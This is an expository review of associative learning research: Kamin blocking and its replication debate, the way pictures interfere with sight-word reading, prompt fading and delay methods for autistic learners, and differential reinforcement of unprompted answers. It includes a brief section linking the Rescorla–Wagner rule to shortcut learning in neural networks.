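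The rats may have stopped noticing the light, or they may have seen it but learned nothing about it because the shock was no surprise. Kamin came to favour the second explanation. When he raised the shock from 1 to 4 milliamperes just as the light joined the noise, the ratio for the light was 0.14, compared with 0.45 when the shock stayed at 1. A strong shock throughout gave 0.36, so the change in the shock seems to have mattered more than its strength. The Rescorla–Wagner rule accounts for this because a stronger shock means a larger *λ* and therefore a new error.

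Later theories returned to attention in a different form. In Nicholas Mackintosh's 1975 model, learners pay more attention to whichever cue best predicts the outcome. In Pearce and Hall's 1980 model, they pay less attention to a cue once its consequences are predictable. An unexpectedly weak outcome should distinguish these theories from the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Under the rule, a weaker shock makes the prediction error negative, so the new cue cannot gain strength. In the attentional theories, any surprise can start learning again.

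The evidence is mixed. *Unblocking in a runway discrimination problem* cites a 1980 experiment by Wagner and others in which, as the rule predicts, a weaker shock did not restore learning about the added cue. In the paper's own runway experiment, a surprising reduction did restore it.

What a teacher should do depends on which theory is right. If the child didn't learn to respond to the word only because the finger already made the toy predictable, removing the finger should be enough to restart learning. But if the child has learned to ignore the letters, they may also need a task that requires looking at them.

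### Pictures beside words

Reading lessons provide an applied test because a picture beside a printed word is an added cue that the child can usually name already. In *A Stimulus Control Analysis of the Picture-Word Problem in Children* (Singh and Solman, 1990), eight students with intellectual disabilities learned words under four daily conditions. In the blocking condition, they saw a picture, then the picture with its word. In another, they saw an enlarged word, then the word with its picture. The other two conditions used the word alone, at normal or enlarged size.

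All eight students read the lowest percentage of words correctly in the blocking condition, and all did better when the enlarged word came first. Singh and Solman changed both the print size and the order, so either could have caused the improvement. Six of the eight did best with no picture. Didden, Prinsen and Sigafoos (2000), in *The blocking effect of pictorial prompts on sight-word reading*, replicated the main result with six students, five of whom learned fastest from words alone.

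Both papers call the effect blocking, but pictures could also hinder reading by overshadowing the words. Including pictures that the child cannot name makes it possible to tell the two apart. Dittlinger and Lerman (2011) did this with three autistic children in *Further analysis of picture interference when teaching word recognition*. The children learned words faster without pictures, whether or not they already knew the pictures. The interference therefore does not require prior learning, although prior learning might make it worse.

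In *Remediation of the picture-text problem for learners exhibiting reading deficits*, Lewis and Cariveau (2025) tested six children in the first to third grades who read poorly but received no special education. Each child read small books in which every sentence ended with a target word. The page showed no picture of the target, one matching picture, or four labelled pictures, one for each word in the set. Before each lesson with a new set, the children could name the pictures but not read the words.

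Jalani, one of six children, got every target right in all but one of his seven sessions with single pictures, yet he never reached the mastery criterion when tested without them. In the lessons without pictures, he started at 12.5% correct and made mistakes in every session, but mastered the words after four sessions. These lessons also included a prompt, because the experimenter supplied the word after each mistake, but it came only after he had looked at the print and tried. Four of the six children needed the most sessions with single pictures or never mastered the words that way. Pictures do not hinder everyone, since Salem, a second-grader, needed two sessions in every condition.

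The four labelled pictures worked about as well as text alone. Five of the six children mastered the words in the same number of sessions or fewer, and Jalani needed only one session to learn the words he had failed to learn from single pictures. The sixth child, Holly, took twice as long as with text alone. All four pictures appeared on every page, so a child had to match the printed word to the label under one of them to know which picture to name.

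Lewis and Cariveau report that, in earlier studies, shrinking or dimming the picture generally worked less well than using text alone. This would make sense if a small picture of a cup identifies the word as well as a large one. But the children liked pictures, choosing a book without them on only 3 of 30 occasions, which is an advantage for the labelled version.

### Fifteen failures to find blocking

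In 2016, Maes, Boddez and colleagues reported fifteen experiments on mice and rats in *The elusive nature of the blocking effect*. None found a statistically significant effect, although textbooks treat blocking as one of the surest findings in the psychology of learning. The combined data were nearly eight times as likely if there was no blocking as if there was. The last experiment used 60 rats and followed a published procedure as closely as possible.

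Maes and colleagues do not deny that blocking occurs, but they suspect that journals have favoured successful experiments and that some of those used poor control groups. Kamin's main control rats, for example, had received no shocks before the joint trials, whereas the blocked rats had received sixteen. In the newer experiments, the control animals first learned about a different signal, so both groups had the same number of shocks beforehand.

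Soto replies in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking* that most of the failures were to be expected. Ten experiments combined two signals of the same sense, such as a tone and a clicker. Several recent theories assume that an animal tends to treat similar signals as one, which weakens competition between them. In three more experiments, the control animals barely responded to the added signal, so there was no learning that could be blocked. Soto's explanation doesn't account for the other two failures.

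If Soto is right, blocking may be weak for many classroom prompts, since the child sees both the finger and the card. But Maes, Krypotos and colleagues reply in *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative* that other researchers have often found blocking with signals perceived by the same sense, and that the theories predict no blocking at all only under extreme assumptions. They also estimate that each of the ten experiments had at least a 70% chance of detecting an effect of the published size. Ten such experiments would all fail only about six times in a million, so the published effects are probably too large, or the conditions differed in some way that nobody has identified.

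Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, defends Kamin and faults the methods of Maes and colleagues. They averaged as many as ten test trials without the outcome, during which both groups could lose their response and become more alike, while Kamin used only the first trial. Seraganian also describes an experiment in which pigeons learned to discriminate using either lines or sounds before colours were added. The pigeons learned less about the colours in both cases, which weakens Soto's argument about signals of the same sense. The pigeons' task also resembles a child choosing a card more than a rat awaiting a shock does.

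Blocking is probably real but less reliable than its reputation suggests. The case against pictures in reading lessons does not depend on blocking, because studies of those lessons measured the interference directly and overshadowing could also cause it.

### The same rule in artificial networks

In the university lecture *Rescorla-Wagner rule*, Braun (2020) writes the rule in neural network notation. The list *u* has a 1 for each cue present and a 0 for each cue absent, and the list *w* gives the strength of each cue. The expected reward is *v* = *w*·*u*, the sum of the strengths of the cues present. If *r* is the actual reward, the error is *δ* = *r* − *v*, and each trial changes *w* by *εδu*, where *ε* is a learning rate.

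Engineers reach the same formula by reducing the squared error ½(*r* − *v*)². Its slope with respect to each weight is −*δu*ᵢ, so a small step downhill changes the weight by *εδu*ᵢ. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff introduced this least-mean-squares rule in 1960. It is the Rescorla–Wagner rule when *r* = *λ* and *ε* = *αβ*. Cues that differ in salience need different learning rates.

A network with one layer of weights and a linear output, trained in this way, will therefore show overshadowing and blocking with exactly the numbers in the examples above. The identity does not show that a child's brain calculates slopes, and evidence against the rule in rats is not evidence about the network. The identity is also not enough to predict what a language model will do, because language models have many layers, so training also changes the features that later layers depend on, and they are not usually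 trained to minimise squared error.

Still, something similar happens in networks with more than one layer. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for it. A gradient is the set of slopes that training uses to adjust the weights. In a simplified network, the most frequent features used up the gradient, and the network learned the rarer ones more slowly.

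*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a network with 500 hidden units trained to separate two groups of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network used both the horizontal and vertical position. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line was enough, the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training, a different architecture and several standard techniques against overfitting did not make it use both.

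The mechanism resembles blocking. Suppose a network is being trained to tell "cup" from "cap", and every image of "cup" has a red border. With cross-entropy, the usual objective for classification, the push on the weights from each image is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the right answer. At the start, *p* is about 0.5. Once the border alone has raised it to 0.99, the push towards learning the letters is one fiftieth of what it was. The push never reaches zero, so blocking is incomplete, but training may end long before the letters have much effect on the network's answers. Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning, because the network relies on a feature that predicts the answer in training but is not part of the intended task.

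The border has this advantage only while it predicts the word perfectly. If some images of "cup" have no border, the network can correct its errors on them only by using the letters. The one-layer network then has zero error only when the weights are 1 for the letters and 0 for the border, though training may take a long time to reach these weights if such images are rare.

How much control a hint gains should also depend on what the network learned before fine-tuning. A language model that can already do the task is like a rat that already fears the noise, with the task corresponding to the noise. A hint added during fine-tuning then has little error left to reduce and should gain little control. If the model cannot yet do the task, more error remains and the hint should gain more control. This prediction extrapolates from a one-layer rule, and developers can test it by fine-tuning both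 kinds of model with the same hints and then removing the hints.

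## Moving control from the prompt to the task

A child can follow a distant finger as easily as a near one, so a teacher has to withdraw her help in a way that gives the child a reason to use the word. Behaviour analysts do this by changing the materials in steps, giving weaker help, or giving the same help later. They also set rules for when to move on and when to go back, which can determine how fast a method appears to work.

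### Changing the materials in steps

Most stimulus fading derives from the psychologist Herbert Terrace's experiments on pigeons. In *Discrimination learning with and without "errors"* (1963), Terrace trained birds to peck a key when it glowed red but not when it glowed green. The usual method was to reward pecking at red for many sessions and then introduce green at full brightness, and birds trained this way pecked at green many times before they stopped. Terrace instead introduced green soon after the birds had begun to peck, and at first made it so dim and brief that they had little chance to respond. He then made it brighter and longer until it differed from red only in colour. These birds hardly ever pecked at green, but birds did make errors if green was introduced late or at full strength.

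A teacher can copy this by printing "cap" very faintly beside a normal "cup" and darkening it over many trials. The added cue is then on the incorrect card, and the child can succeed early on by choosing whichever word is darker. Terrace's birds could have relied on brightness too, but their behaviour came under the control of colour before the difference in brightness disappeared. Gradual fading allows time for this shift but does not guarantee it.

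In a companion experiment, Terrace took pigeons that could already tell red from green and taught them to tell a vertical line from a horizontal one. He used superimposition, laying the lines over the colours and gradually dimming the colours. The birds transferred to the lines with few or no errors. The 1976 experiment with coloured prompts used much the same method on children, with far worse results. Success with pigeons and simple lines is therefore a poor guide to whether superimposition will work in a given lesson.

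An added colour may work better when it draws attention to the property that matters. In *Teaching pigeons an abstract relational rule*, Herrnstein, Vaughan and colleagues (1989) tried to teach pigeons to tell whether a dot lay inside or outside a closed curve. The birds failed in 49 sessions with 80 different figures. They then learned when the experimenters coloured the inside of each curve bright red, and later a darker red. To use the red, a bird had to look at where the dot was in relation to it, which is close to what the original task required.

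Within-stimulus shaping changes the form of the target stimulus instead of its brightness. To teach "cup" against "cap", a teacher could start with a "u" drawn as a deep bucket and an "a" drawn as a solid disc, then gradually redraw both across a dozen sets of cards until they are ordinary letters. From the first trial, the child compares the middle letters. This can still fail if the child relies on a feature that the redrawing removes, such as the blackness of the disc.

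With all of these methods, the trainer usually moves to the next step after a run of correct responses and returns to an earlier one after errors. A learner who is using the wrong feature can pass every step except the last, because the feature remains usable until then. Going back one step restores the feature, so the learner succeeds again, and the trainer may conclude that the last step was too large. Probing without the prompt at each step, as Wolfe and Cuvo did, reveals the problem much earlier.

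### Giving less help

Most-to-least prompting starts with enough help to make a correct response almost certain. *Improving Use of Social Communicative Gestures by Children with Autism* (2026) looked for the least intrusive prompt that got each child to point correctly on three trials in a row. Ten of the 12 children had to start with full physical guidance, and the other two with a model.

In *Assessment to identify learner-specific prompt and prompt-fading procedures for children with autism*, Schnell, Vladescu and colleagues (2020) give exact rules for when to weaken a prompt and when to strengthen it again. They taught three autistic boys, aged three to five, to pick the named picture out of three. When the prompt was a model, the experimenter began by touching the correct picture for three seconds. At the next levels she touched it for one second, then only held a finger about 15 centimetres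 above it, and finally gave no help. She moved to a weaker prompt after two sessions in a row without a mistake. If a boy made a mistake with a weaker prompt, she repeated the trial with the strongest one. If he made mistakes on at least half the trials, she went back a level.

The weakness is that a boy could pass all three levels of help by following the pointing finger without listening to the words, and nobody would find out until the pointing stopped.

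Least-to-most prompting uses the same levels in the opposite order, within a single trial. The experimenter named a picture and gave the boy five seconds to respond. If he chose wrongly or did nothing, she named it again and held her finger above it, then touched it briefly, then touched it for three seconds, stopping as soon as he was correct. Every trial starts without help, so a boy who has learned the word never reaches the prompts, and the teacher needs no rule for when to reduce help. The unprompted start also serves as a probe, which lets the teacher see from day to day whether control is passing to the word.

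Least-to-most prompting lets the learner make mistakes from the start, and a mistake can delay the reward only briefly. Schnell and colleagues gave the same praise and snack for a correct response with help as for one without, so a boy who guessed or sat still would still get a snack within a few prompts.

### Giving the help later

Prompt delay keeps the prompt at full strength but presents it after a pause. Touchette (1971) used this method in *Transfer of stimulus control* to find the trial on which control transfers. The participants had severe intellectual disabilities and had already learned to press a red key. Touchette put a black figure on each key and delayed the red a little longer after each correct response. At first the participants waited for the red. When they began to press the correct key before the red appeared, only the figures could be guiding them.

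The same method works with cards and a pointing finger. Suppose a teacher lays down "cup" and "cap", always asks for "cup", and shuffles the cards between trials. She points one second later after each correct response and one second sooner after each mistake. A child's record might look like this:

| Trial | Teacher points after | Child touches a card after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | 0.8 s | Right, with help |
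| 2 | 1 s | 1.9 s | Right, with help |
| 3 | 2 s | 2.7 s | Right, with help |
| 4 | 3 s | 1.6 s | Wrong, before the finger |
| 5 | 2 s | 2.8 s | Right, with help |
| 6 | 3 s | 3.9 s | Right, with help |
| 7 | 4 s | 2.1 s | Right, before the finger |
| 8 | 5 s | 1.7 s | Right, before the finger |
| 9 | 6 s | 1.4 s | Right, before the finger |
| 10 | 7 s | 1.3 s | Right, before the finger |
| 11 | 8 s | 1.3 s | Right, before the finger |

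Up to trial 6, the child's correct responses come just under a second after the teacher points, however long the teacher waits before pointing. From trial 7 on, they come before the teacher points. Trial 7 alone is weak evidence that control has moved to the task, because a child who guesses between two cards is right half the time, and trial 4 shows that this child sometimes guesses. The probability of guessing correctly five times in a row is 1 in 32, so by trial 11 the evidence is fairly good.

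The table shows only when the child stopped waiting for the finger. The child may have recognised "cup" on trial 5 and waited anyway, so the word gained control by trial 7 at the latest, assuming the later responses were not guesses.

In classrooms, teachers usually change the delay between sessions instead of between trials. O'Neill, McDowell and Leslie (2020), in *A Comparison of Variations of Prompt Delay During Instruction*, taught four pupils aged 11 to 18, all with autism and severe learning difficulties, to name the flags of countries. In every version, the experimenter prompted the pupil by saying the name, with no delay in the first session. In progressive delay, the pause then grew by one second at a time, up to five. In constant delay, it increased to either two or five seconds and stayed there. A pupil moved up a delay level after eight or nine correct answers out of nine, and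 moved down after two errors in a row or three in total.

Other researchers go back further when a learner fails. *Acquisition of Incidental Bidirectional Naming* (2025), which required participants to repeat an object's name, raised the delay from zero to six seconds but returned it to zero if a participant had not spoken by then.

Delaying the prompt fails when the learner guesses before it or always waits for it. Guessing causes immediate errors, which the rules address. Waiting can go unnoticed. O'Neill and colleagues, for example, counted prompted answers as correct when deciding whether to lengthen the delay, so a pupil who only repeated the experimenter's words would have scored nine out of nine in every session until the final test without prompts.

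### Comparing the methods

Time delay is the most common of these methods, at least for teaching people to make requests. *Establishing Functional Communication Responses and Mands* (2026), a review of research on training that replaces problem behaviour with a request, found time delay in 68.2% of applications, least-to-most prompting in 12.4% and most-to-least in 9.4%.

Schnell and colleagues compared all three twice with each boy, using new words every time. They first established which type of prompt suited each boy: full physical guidance for Ethan and a model for Alex and Zelda. The table shows the number of training sessions each boy needed in the two comparisons, with his total errors in brackets.

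| Boy | Least-to-most | Most-to-least | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethan | 4 and 3 (2) | 10 and 10 (0) | 5 and 8 (0) |
| Alex | 7 and 6 (0) | 8 and 11 (0) | Not mastered (41) |
| Zelda | 5 and 4 (5) | 8 and 8 (0) | 7 and 5 (1) |

Least-to-most prompting was fastest every time and produced surprisingly few errors. But most-to-least prompting had almost no chance of being faster, because it required two perfect sessions at each level of help, and mastery took two more without help. That makes at least eight sessions with a model and ten with physical guidance, which had an extra level. The minimum for least-to-most prompting was two. In five of the six comparisons, the boys finished most-to-least prompting in exactly the minimum number of sessions, so they may have known the words long before they could show it under the rules.

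The result for delay is also hard to interpret. Schnell and colleagues call their version progressive, but it had only two settings, zero and two seconds, which O'Neill and colleagues would call a constant two-second delay. Alex failed with it in both comparisons, but he had mastered other words earlier in the study with the same prompt and delays.

Other experiments have not produced the same ranking. Schnell and colleagues describe two of them. In Seaver and Bourret (2014), ten autistic participants learned to build structures out of blocks, and the fastest method varied from person to person. In Cengher and colleagues (2015), three preschoolers learned to follow simple instructions, and all three learned faster with most-to-least prompting, the opposite of what Schnell and colleagues found.

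Libby and colleagues (2008) taught autistic children to build Lego structures. Every child learned with most-to-least prompting and made fewer errors with it, but three learned faster with least-to-most. In a second experiment, they added a short pause before each prompt in the most-to-least sequence. According to O'Neill and colleagues, the three children in that experiment learned nearly as fast as with least-to-most prompting and made fewer errors. The pause lets a child act alone at every level of help, which plain most-to-least prompting does not allow until the end. If the rules slowed the boys taught by Schnell and colleagues, a pause like this would have been the obvious remedy.

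*A systematic evaluation of prompt fading methods during conditional discrimination training* tested a similar combination against least-to-most prompting and progressive delay with three autistic boys. It also notes that researchers have rarely asked which method learners prefer. That seems an important omission, because the methods differ in how often an adult takes hold of a child's hand.

In 2018, Cengher and colleagues reviewed studies that compared two or more ways of fading prompts. O'Neill and colleagues cite that review when they suggest that differences in procedure explain some of the conflicting results. Cengher, Kim and Fienup (2019), in *A Review of Prompt-Fading Procedures, Part II*, reviewed studies that varied the settings and components of a single method. This is probably the more useful comparison, because "most-to-least" may be much slower in one study than in another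 if they use different rules for moving to the next prompt level.

The flag lessons are a comparison of this narrower type. Here are the training trials each pupil needed, with errors in brackets:

| Pupil | Progressive, up to 5 s | Constant, 5 s | Constant, 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seamus | 63 (2) | 90 (6) | 117 (9) |
| Cian | 108 (1) | 144 (7) | 117 (5) |
| Cahil | 153 (16) | 198 (38) | 144 (26) |
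| Eimear | 117 (6) | 225 (50) | 261 (77) |

Progressive delay needed the fewest trials for three of the four pupils. The fourth, Cahil, made no clear progress under any condition until O'Neill and colleagues cut each of his sets from three flags to two. Overall, pupils made errors on 6% of trials with progressive delay, 15% with the constant five-second delay and 18% with the constant two-second delay.

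Eimear accounts for much of that gap. Without her, the figures are 6%, 12% and 11%, which still favour progressive delay. O'Neill and colleagues recognise that some of the difference comes from the procedure itself, because a pupil who has only one second before the prompt has little time to say anything wrong. The reduction in trials is less consistent, but it is better evidence that progressive delay helps.

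In an earlier study by O'Neill and colleagues (2018), progressive delay also worked better for three of four participants. But in an experiment by Ault, Gast and Wolery (1988), three learners did slightly better with a constant five-second delay than with one that grew to eight seconds. O'Neill and colleagues recommend progressive delay as a first choice and say another laboratory should try to replicate their result. The recommendation seems reasonable, mainly because progressive delay has little downside even if its advantage turns out to be small.

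### Making the learner look and listen

None of these methods ensures that the learner takes in the target stimulus before the help arrives. One solution is to require a differential observing response, an action that the learner must perform before choosing and that differs for each stimulus. The trainer can then check that the learner has told the stimuli apart. O'Neill and colleagues used this term for having pupils touch each flag, but a pupil touches every flag in the same way. Touching shows that the pupil found the card, but it is little evidence that the pupil noticed the pattern on it.

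In *Stimulus overselectivity and observing behavior in mental retardation*, Dube and McIlvane describe a laboratory task that detects narrow attention. The learner sees two or more sample pictures together and later must find a match for one of them. Since the learner cannot know which sample will matter, a high score requires attention to all of them, and a learner who attends to only one will get an intermediate score.

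In an experiment published in 1999, Dube and McIlvane added a step for three people with intellectual disabilities who had scored in this way. While the pair of samples was still in view, the participant had to pick out an identical pair, which required looking at both pictures. Accuracy on the main task rose, but fell back to intermediate levels when the researchers dropped the extra step.

Farber, Dickson and Dube repeated this on a larger scale in *Reducing Overselective Stimulus Control with Differential Observing Responses* (2017). Their first experiment included 22 special-education students who had shown overselectivity on the two-sample task. Nineteen learned the extra matching step, and 16 of those became substantially more accurate. Accuracy declined when the researchers withdrew the step completely after ten sessions. In a second experiment they withdrew it more gradually, and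 most participants stayed highly accurate while doing the step on only some trials.

The students had therefore come to depend on the observing response, much as other learners depend on a prompt. This is better than depending on a teacher's pointing, because the student still has to work out the answer. But the teacher then has to fade the observing response too, and the experiments do not show that most students could do without it altogether.

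When the task starts with a spoken word, the learner can repeat the word before choosing. *Establishing initial auditory-visual conditional discriminations and emergence of initial tacts* (2019) describes a therapist who required this. She laid out three pictures, gently blocked the child's hands and said a word such as "whistle". If the child repeated it within five seconds, she moved her hand away and let the child choose. This kept the child from grabbing a picture before hearing the word, which Miles often did on Niland's tablet.

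An identity-matching prompt directs the child's attention to the pictures instead. After a mistake, the therapist holds up a copy of the correct picture, and the child has to compare it with the ones on the table. Fisher, Kodak and Moore (2007) put this step into a least-to-most sequence, before the therapist pointed. The two autistic children in the study learned with it but not from a model, probably because a child can copy a touch without examining any picture. But a child can also match the copy without having listened to the word, so for a task that involves both hearing and looking, it would make sense to combine the matching prompt with a requirement to repeat the word.

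*Exploring the Potential of Matching-to-Sample-Based Training Protocols to Enhance Language Abilities* describes another option, prompting by exclusion. A child who already knows "dog" and "cat" hears "bird" and sees all three pictures. The child can find the bird by rejecting the two familiar animals, which requires looking at the pictures and noticing that the word is new. But the child would make the same choice for any new word. To find out whether the child has learned "bird", the teacher has to test the word later among other pictures that were new at the same time.

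### Whether mistakes do harm

Terrace's experiments started a long dispute about whether teachers should try to prevent errors. Only the pigeons that had learned with errors showed what Terrace called emotional responses to the green key and later pecked at it in occasional bursts. If errors have lasting side effects, a method that prevents errors is better even when it takes longer.

People can react strongly too. In *Ellen P. Reese* (2025), an interview with the behaviour analyst of that name, Reese recalls an experiment on testing the eyesight of men with severe disabilities. In one condition, the experimenters rewarded only correct responses and did not guide the men towards them. The men swore, banged on the walls and broke things, and the experimenter telephoned to say that she could not go on. Reese saw no such behaviour in the other conditions. This is good evidence against leaving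 people to fail repeatedly, but we can infer much less from it about a child who makes a mistake under least-to-most prompting and gets help within seconds.

Errors may also interfere with later lessons. O'Neill and colleagues describe a study by Cengher and colleagues (2016) in which the researchers first taught four children some material with least-to-most prompting, the less efficient method for these children, and left other material untaught. They then taught both sets with most-to-least prompting. Three of the children learned the previously untaught material, but none mastered the material from the earlier lessons. They had practised that material more, so the failed lessons seem to have taught them something that got in the way. Failure does not always have this effect, since Herrnstein's pigeons learned their task after 49 unsuccessful sessions.

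The strongest objection to errorless teaching is that its results may be fragile. Terrace (1969), in *Extinction of a discriminative operant following discrimination learning with and without errors*, found that an errorless discrimination could break down once rewards stopped. The discrimination lasted in birds that had earlier received food for only some correct pecks. A teacher can apply this by making rewards less frequent before lessons end, which is also closer to ordinary life.

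Terrace's view that the green key became neutral for errorless birds, rather than a signal against pecking, now looks wrong. The birds in Terrace's tests pecked too little at any colour for a difference to show up. When later experimenters kept giving occasional food during the test, most errorless birds pecked least at the colour they had learned to avoid.

Errorless learning might also make it harder to adapt when the rules change. *Reversal following Errorless Discrimination Learning* (1976) tested this with six pigeons by swapping the meanings of red and green. Most of the birds adapted at about the same rate, whether they had been trained with Terrace's method or the usual one, but one trained with Terrace's method took much longer. With three birds in each group, one slow bird could be chance.

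In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which describes learning from surprise, "error" means an unexpected outcome. Such an outcome can follow a correct answer, so the rule doesn't imply that learners need to make mistakes. When a child hesitantly but correctly touches "cup" during a pause and gets an unexpected toy, the word gains associative strength.

Mistakes are also more useful in some tasks than in others. A child who guesses among three cards can learn from the lucky guesses, but a child who hasn't been taught a flag's name is unlikely to guess it. In the control condition of O'Neill and colleagues' study, pupils could earn tokens for naming flags correctly but nobody told them the names, and 620 of the 630 trials ended in errors. One pupil, Seamus, gave nine of the ten correct answers, probably because he had learned one of the flags from a world map put up by another classroom. For a task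 like this, a teacher has to supply the answer at first. Where guessing can succeed, a few mistakes are acceptable because they let the teacher find out early that the child is following the finger, provided that help comes soon after each one.

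## When learners wait for the prompt

A learner can know the answer and hold back until help arrives, as Silas did with his finger over the correct picture. This is a second way prompt dependence can develop, even when the learner has noticed everything that matters in the task. If a teacher gives the same toy for prompted and unprompted answers, a child who waits for her to point gets the toy every time and never has to read. Gorgan quotes what McClannahan and Krantz wrote in 1999 about teaching with prompts: "Passive waiting is one of the responses that is repeatedly rewarded." They thought this might explain why many autistic children who have learned to talk do not speak unless someone tells them to.

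### What waiting is worth

Suppose the teacher lays out cards reading "cup", "cap" and "hat", names one, and waits five seconds before pointing to it. A correct answer earns a toy, and a mistake ends the trial without one. The child gets the toy on 60% of trials by answering at once, and on every trial by waiting for the teacher to point. Even a child who could read the cards with 95% accuracy would get the toy on more trials by waiting.

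The teacher can change this by giving a smaller reward for prompted answers. Let *p* be the child's accuracy without help, here 0.6, and let *r* be the reward's value for a prompted answer, compared with 1 for an unprompted one. Answering at once earns *p* on average and waiting earns *r*, so answering at once is better when *r* is less than *p*.

The threshold is different if the teacher points after a mistake and gives the lesser reward once the child corrects it. Answering at once then earns *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*, which is more than *r* whenever *r* is below 1. Any reduction in the reward for prompted answers is enough, as the last column shows:

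| Reward for a prompted answer | Waiting earns | Answering earns if a mistake ends the trial | Answering earns if help follows a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

These figures leave out the effort of reading the cards. If that effort cancels out a tenth of a toy's value to the child, the reward for prompted answers has to fall below 0.5 when a mistake ends the trial, and below about 0.83 when help follows a mistake. A child who hates being wrong has another reason to wait.

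The teacher can also cut the reward for prompted answers too far. A child who cannot read at all will guess right one time in three. If prompted answers earn nothing, guessing earns an average of 0.33 of a full reward and waiting earns 0, so the child does better by guessing before the teacher can help. If a mistake ends the trial, giving half the reward for prompted answers avoids this, because a child who can read well enough to be right 60% of the time earns more by answering, and a child who can only guess earns more by waiting. If the teacher helps after a mistake, guessing earns more than waiting at any reduced reward, but the child who guesses at least finds out the right answer each time.

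The calculation shows only which habit brings more reward, and therefore which one reinforcement should strengthen over many trials. Children do not do the calculation themselves. It assumes that the child tries both habits. A child who always waits never receives the better reward for answering alone, so the difference in rewards may have no effect.

### Better rewards for unprompted answers

Prompt delay itself favours answering alone in one respect, because a child who does not wait for the prompt gets the toy sooner. Touchette and Howard (1984) varied how often three students with severe intellectual disabilities earned a reward before and after a delayed prompt. The students came to respond to the task itself rather than the prompt even when the rewards favoured prompted answers, although they did so sooner when the rewards favoured unprompted ones. Rewarding prompted answers generously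 therefore does not make every learner wait for the prompt.

Behaviour analysts call the usual remedy differential reinforcement of unprompted responses. The teacher keeps the best rewards for unaided answers and gives something less preferred, smaller or less frequent for prompted ones. Karsten (2007), in *The Effects of Differential Reinforcement of Unprompted Responding on Skill Acquisition*, noted that this advice was common but had little published evidence behind it. Karsten taught two autistic children to put pictures in order and to name things. Unprompted answers always earned praise and food. Prompted answers earned only praise for some of the material, and praise and food for the rest. The children learned reliably only with the unequal rewards, a result that Karsten and Carr published in 2009.

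Those two children were a small sample, and both were learning new skills. Cividini-Motta and Ahearn (2013), in *Effects of two variations of differential reinforcement on prompt dependency*, selected four autistic participants who already depended on prompts, having waited for them on at least 80% of trials in a matching task. They then taught each participant three sets of word–picture relations. An unprompted correct answer always earned the participant's favourite item. A prompted answer earned the same item in one set, a moderately preferred item in another, and nothing in the third.

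None of the four learned the set with equal rewards. Three did best when prompted answers earned the moderately preferred item, and one did best when they earned nothing. The calculation above may explain the result for those three, because a learner who still needs help does badly by waiting for it if prompted answers earn nothing. They may also have stopped following prompts that never led to a reward, and so learned less from them. Choosing the lesser reward is difficult because a preference test ranks items without showing how much more a child likes one than another. If a child likes the second-choice toy almost as much as the first, the child has little reason to stop waiting for the prompt.

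Rewarding unprompted answers more than prompted ones does not help every learner. Hausman, Ingvarsson and Kahng (2014) compared rewarding only unprompted answers with rewarding both kinds in three adults with intellectual disabilities. According to Behaviorist Book Club, two doubled their unprompted answers when prompted ones stopped earning rewards, but the third hardly changed. Some autistic children have learned to name things equally well under both arrangements, so a teacher whose pupil is progressing with equal rewards has no urgent reason to change them.

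When researchers compared when to start rewarding prompted answers less than unprompted ones, starting from the beginning was the most efficient in six of seven comparisons with three autistic children. Gorgan suggests rewarding prompted answers fully at first, so that the learner quickly comes to follow the prompt, and reducing the reward later. But this delay seems to give children time to get used to waiting for the prompt.

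### Waiting and not knowing look alike

A child may wait for the prompt because waiting guarantees the toy or because the letters mean nothing to them, and the record will look the same either way. Oppenheimer, Saunders and Spradlin (1993), in *Investigating the generality of the delayed-prompt effect*, tried to repeat Touchette's 1971 experiment, in which people began to press the correct key before it turned red. Only four of their 34 participants learned without errors. Ten pressed before the red appeared and were wrong, and twelve never pressed before it.

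A separate test of the discrimination showed that five of the participants who had waited had learned it, while at least six had not. Those five seemed to treat the red as permission to respond. If this sample is typical, waiting is almost no evidence of whether a learner knows the answer.

The obvious next step is a probe without the prompt, but a child who is used to waiting for the prompt may not respond. A teacher should therefore record silence separately from mistakes. A silent child who scores zero over nine trials seems to do worse than a guesser who scores three, but the zero is less informative because the silent child may be able to read every card.

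The best evidence of whether a child already knew the words comes from the first session after the teacher stops pointing, waits longer or offers a better reward for unaided answers. A child who gets eight or nine out of nine right in that session must have known most of the words already, since a guesser would do so only about once in a thousand sessions. If the score climbs slowly over many sessions, the child is probably learning the words from the new rewards. A poor score in the first session is harder to interpret because the child may still be expecting help.

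Waiting can also be a symptom of poor stimulus control. In *A Note on Transfer of Stimulus Control in the Delayed-Cue Procedure*, Glat, Gould and colleagues (1994) asked one person with a moderate intellectual disability to match printed words to spoken names. In three experiments, this person usually waited for the delayed cue unless required to repeat each spoken name first.

Saying the name aloud requires the learner to take in the word. If this person had waited only because prompted answers were a safe way to earn rewards, repeating the names should have made little difference. More probably, the person was not telling the spoken names apart well enough to answer. Such a learner's accuracy is close to chance, and the calculation shows that waiting then makes sense. This evidence comes from only one person, though, and having to speak may instead have helped by breaking a habit of sitting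 still.

### Treating established dependence

Most research on differential reinforcement aims to prevent dependence while someone learns a new skill. Gorgan knew of only one earlier study on treating dependence that had already developed, by Bourret, Vollmer and Rapp (2004). One of their participants asked for things only after hearing a sentence such as "If you want this, ask me for it." The researchers faded the sentence until the participant made two different requests without it.

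Gorgan compared three treatments in each of four participants. Ralph worked on household chores, and Benny, Mario and Finn worked on two-word descriptions of toy animals. Each treatment had its own chore or set of three descriptions.

- Better rewards: an unprompted correct response earned praise plus a snack, a token or 20 seconds with a favourite item. After five seconds of silence or a mistake, Gorgan gave a prompt, and a prompted response earned only praise.
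- Prompt fading: both kinds of response earned the full reward, but the prompt became shorter, for example from "frog jumping" to "frog ju" and then "fr".
- No prompts: the participant had ten seconds to respond and earned the full reward for a correct response. Otherwise Gorgan ended the trial, or in the case of a chore, did that step for Ralph and went on to the next.

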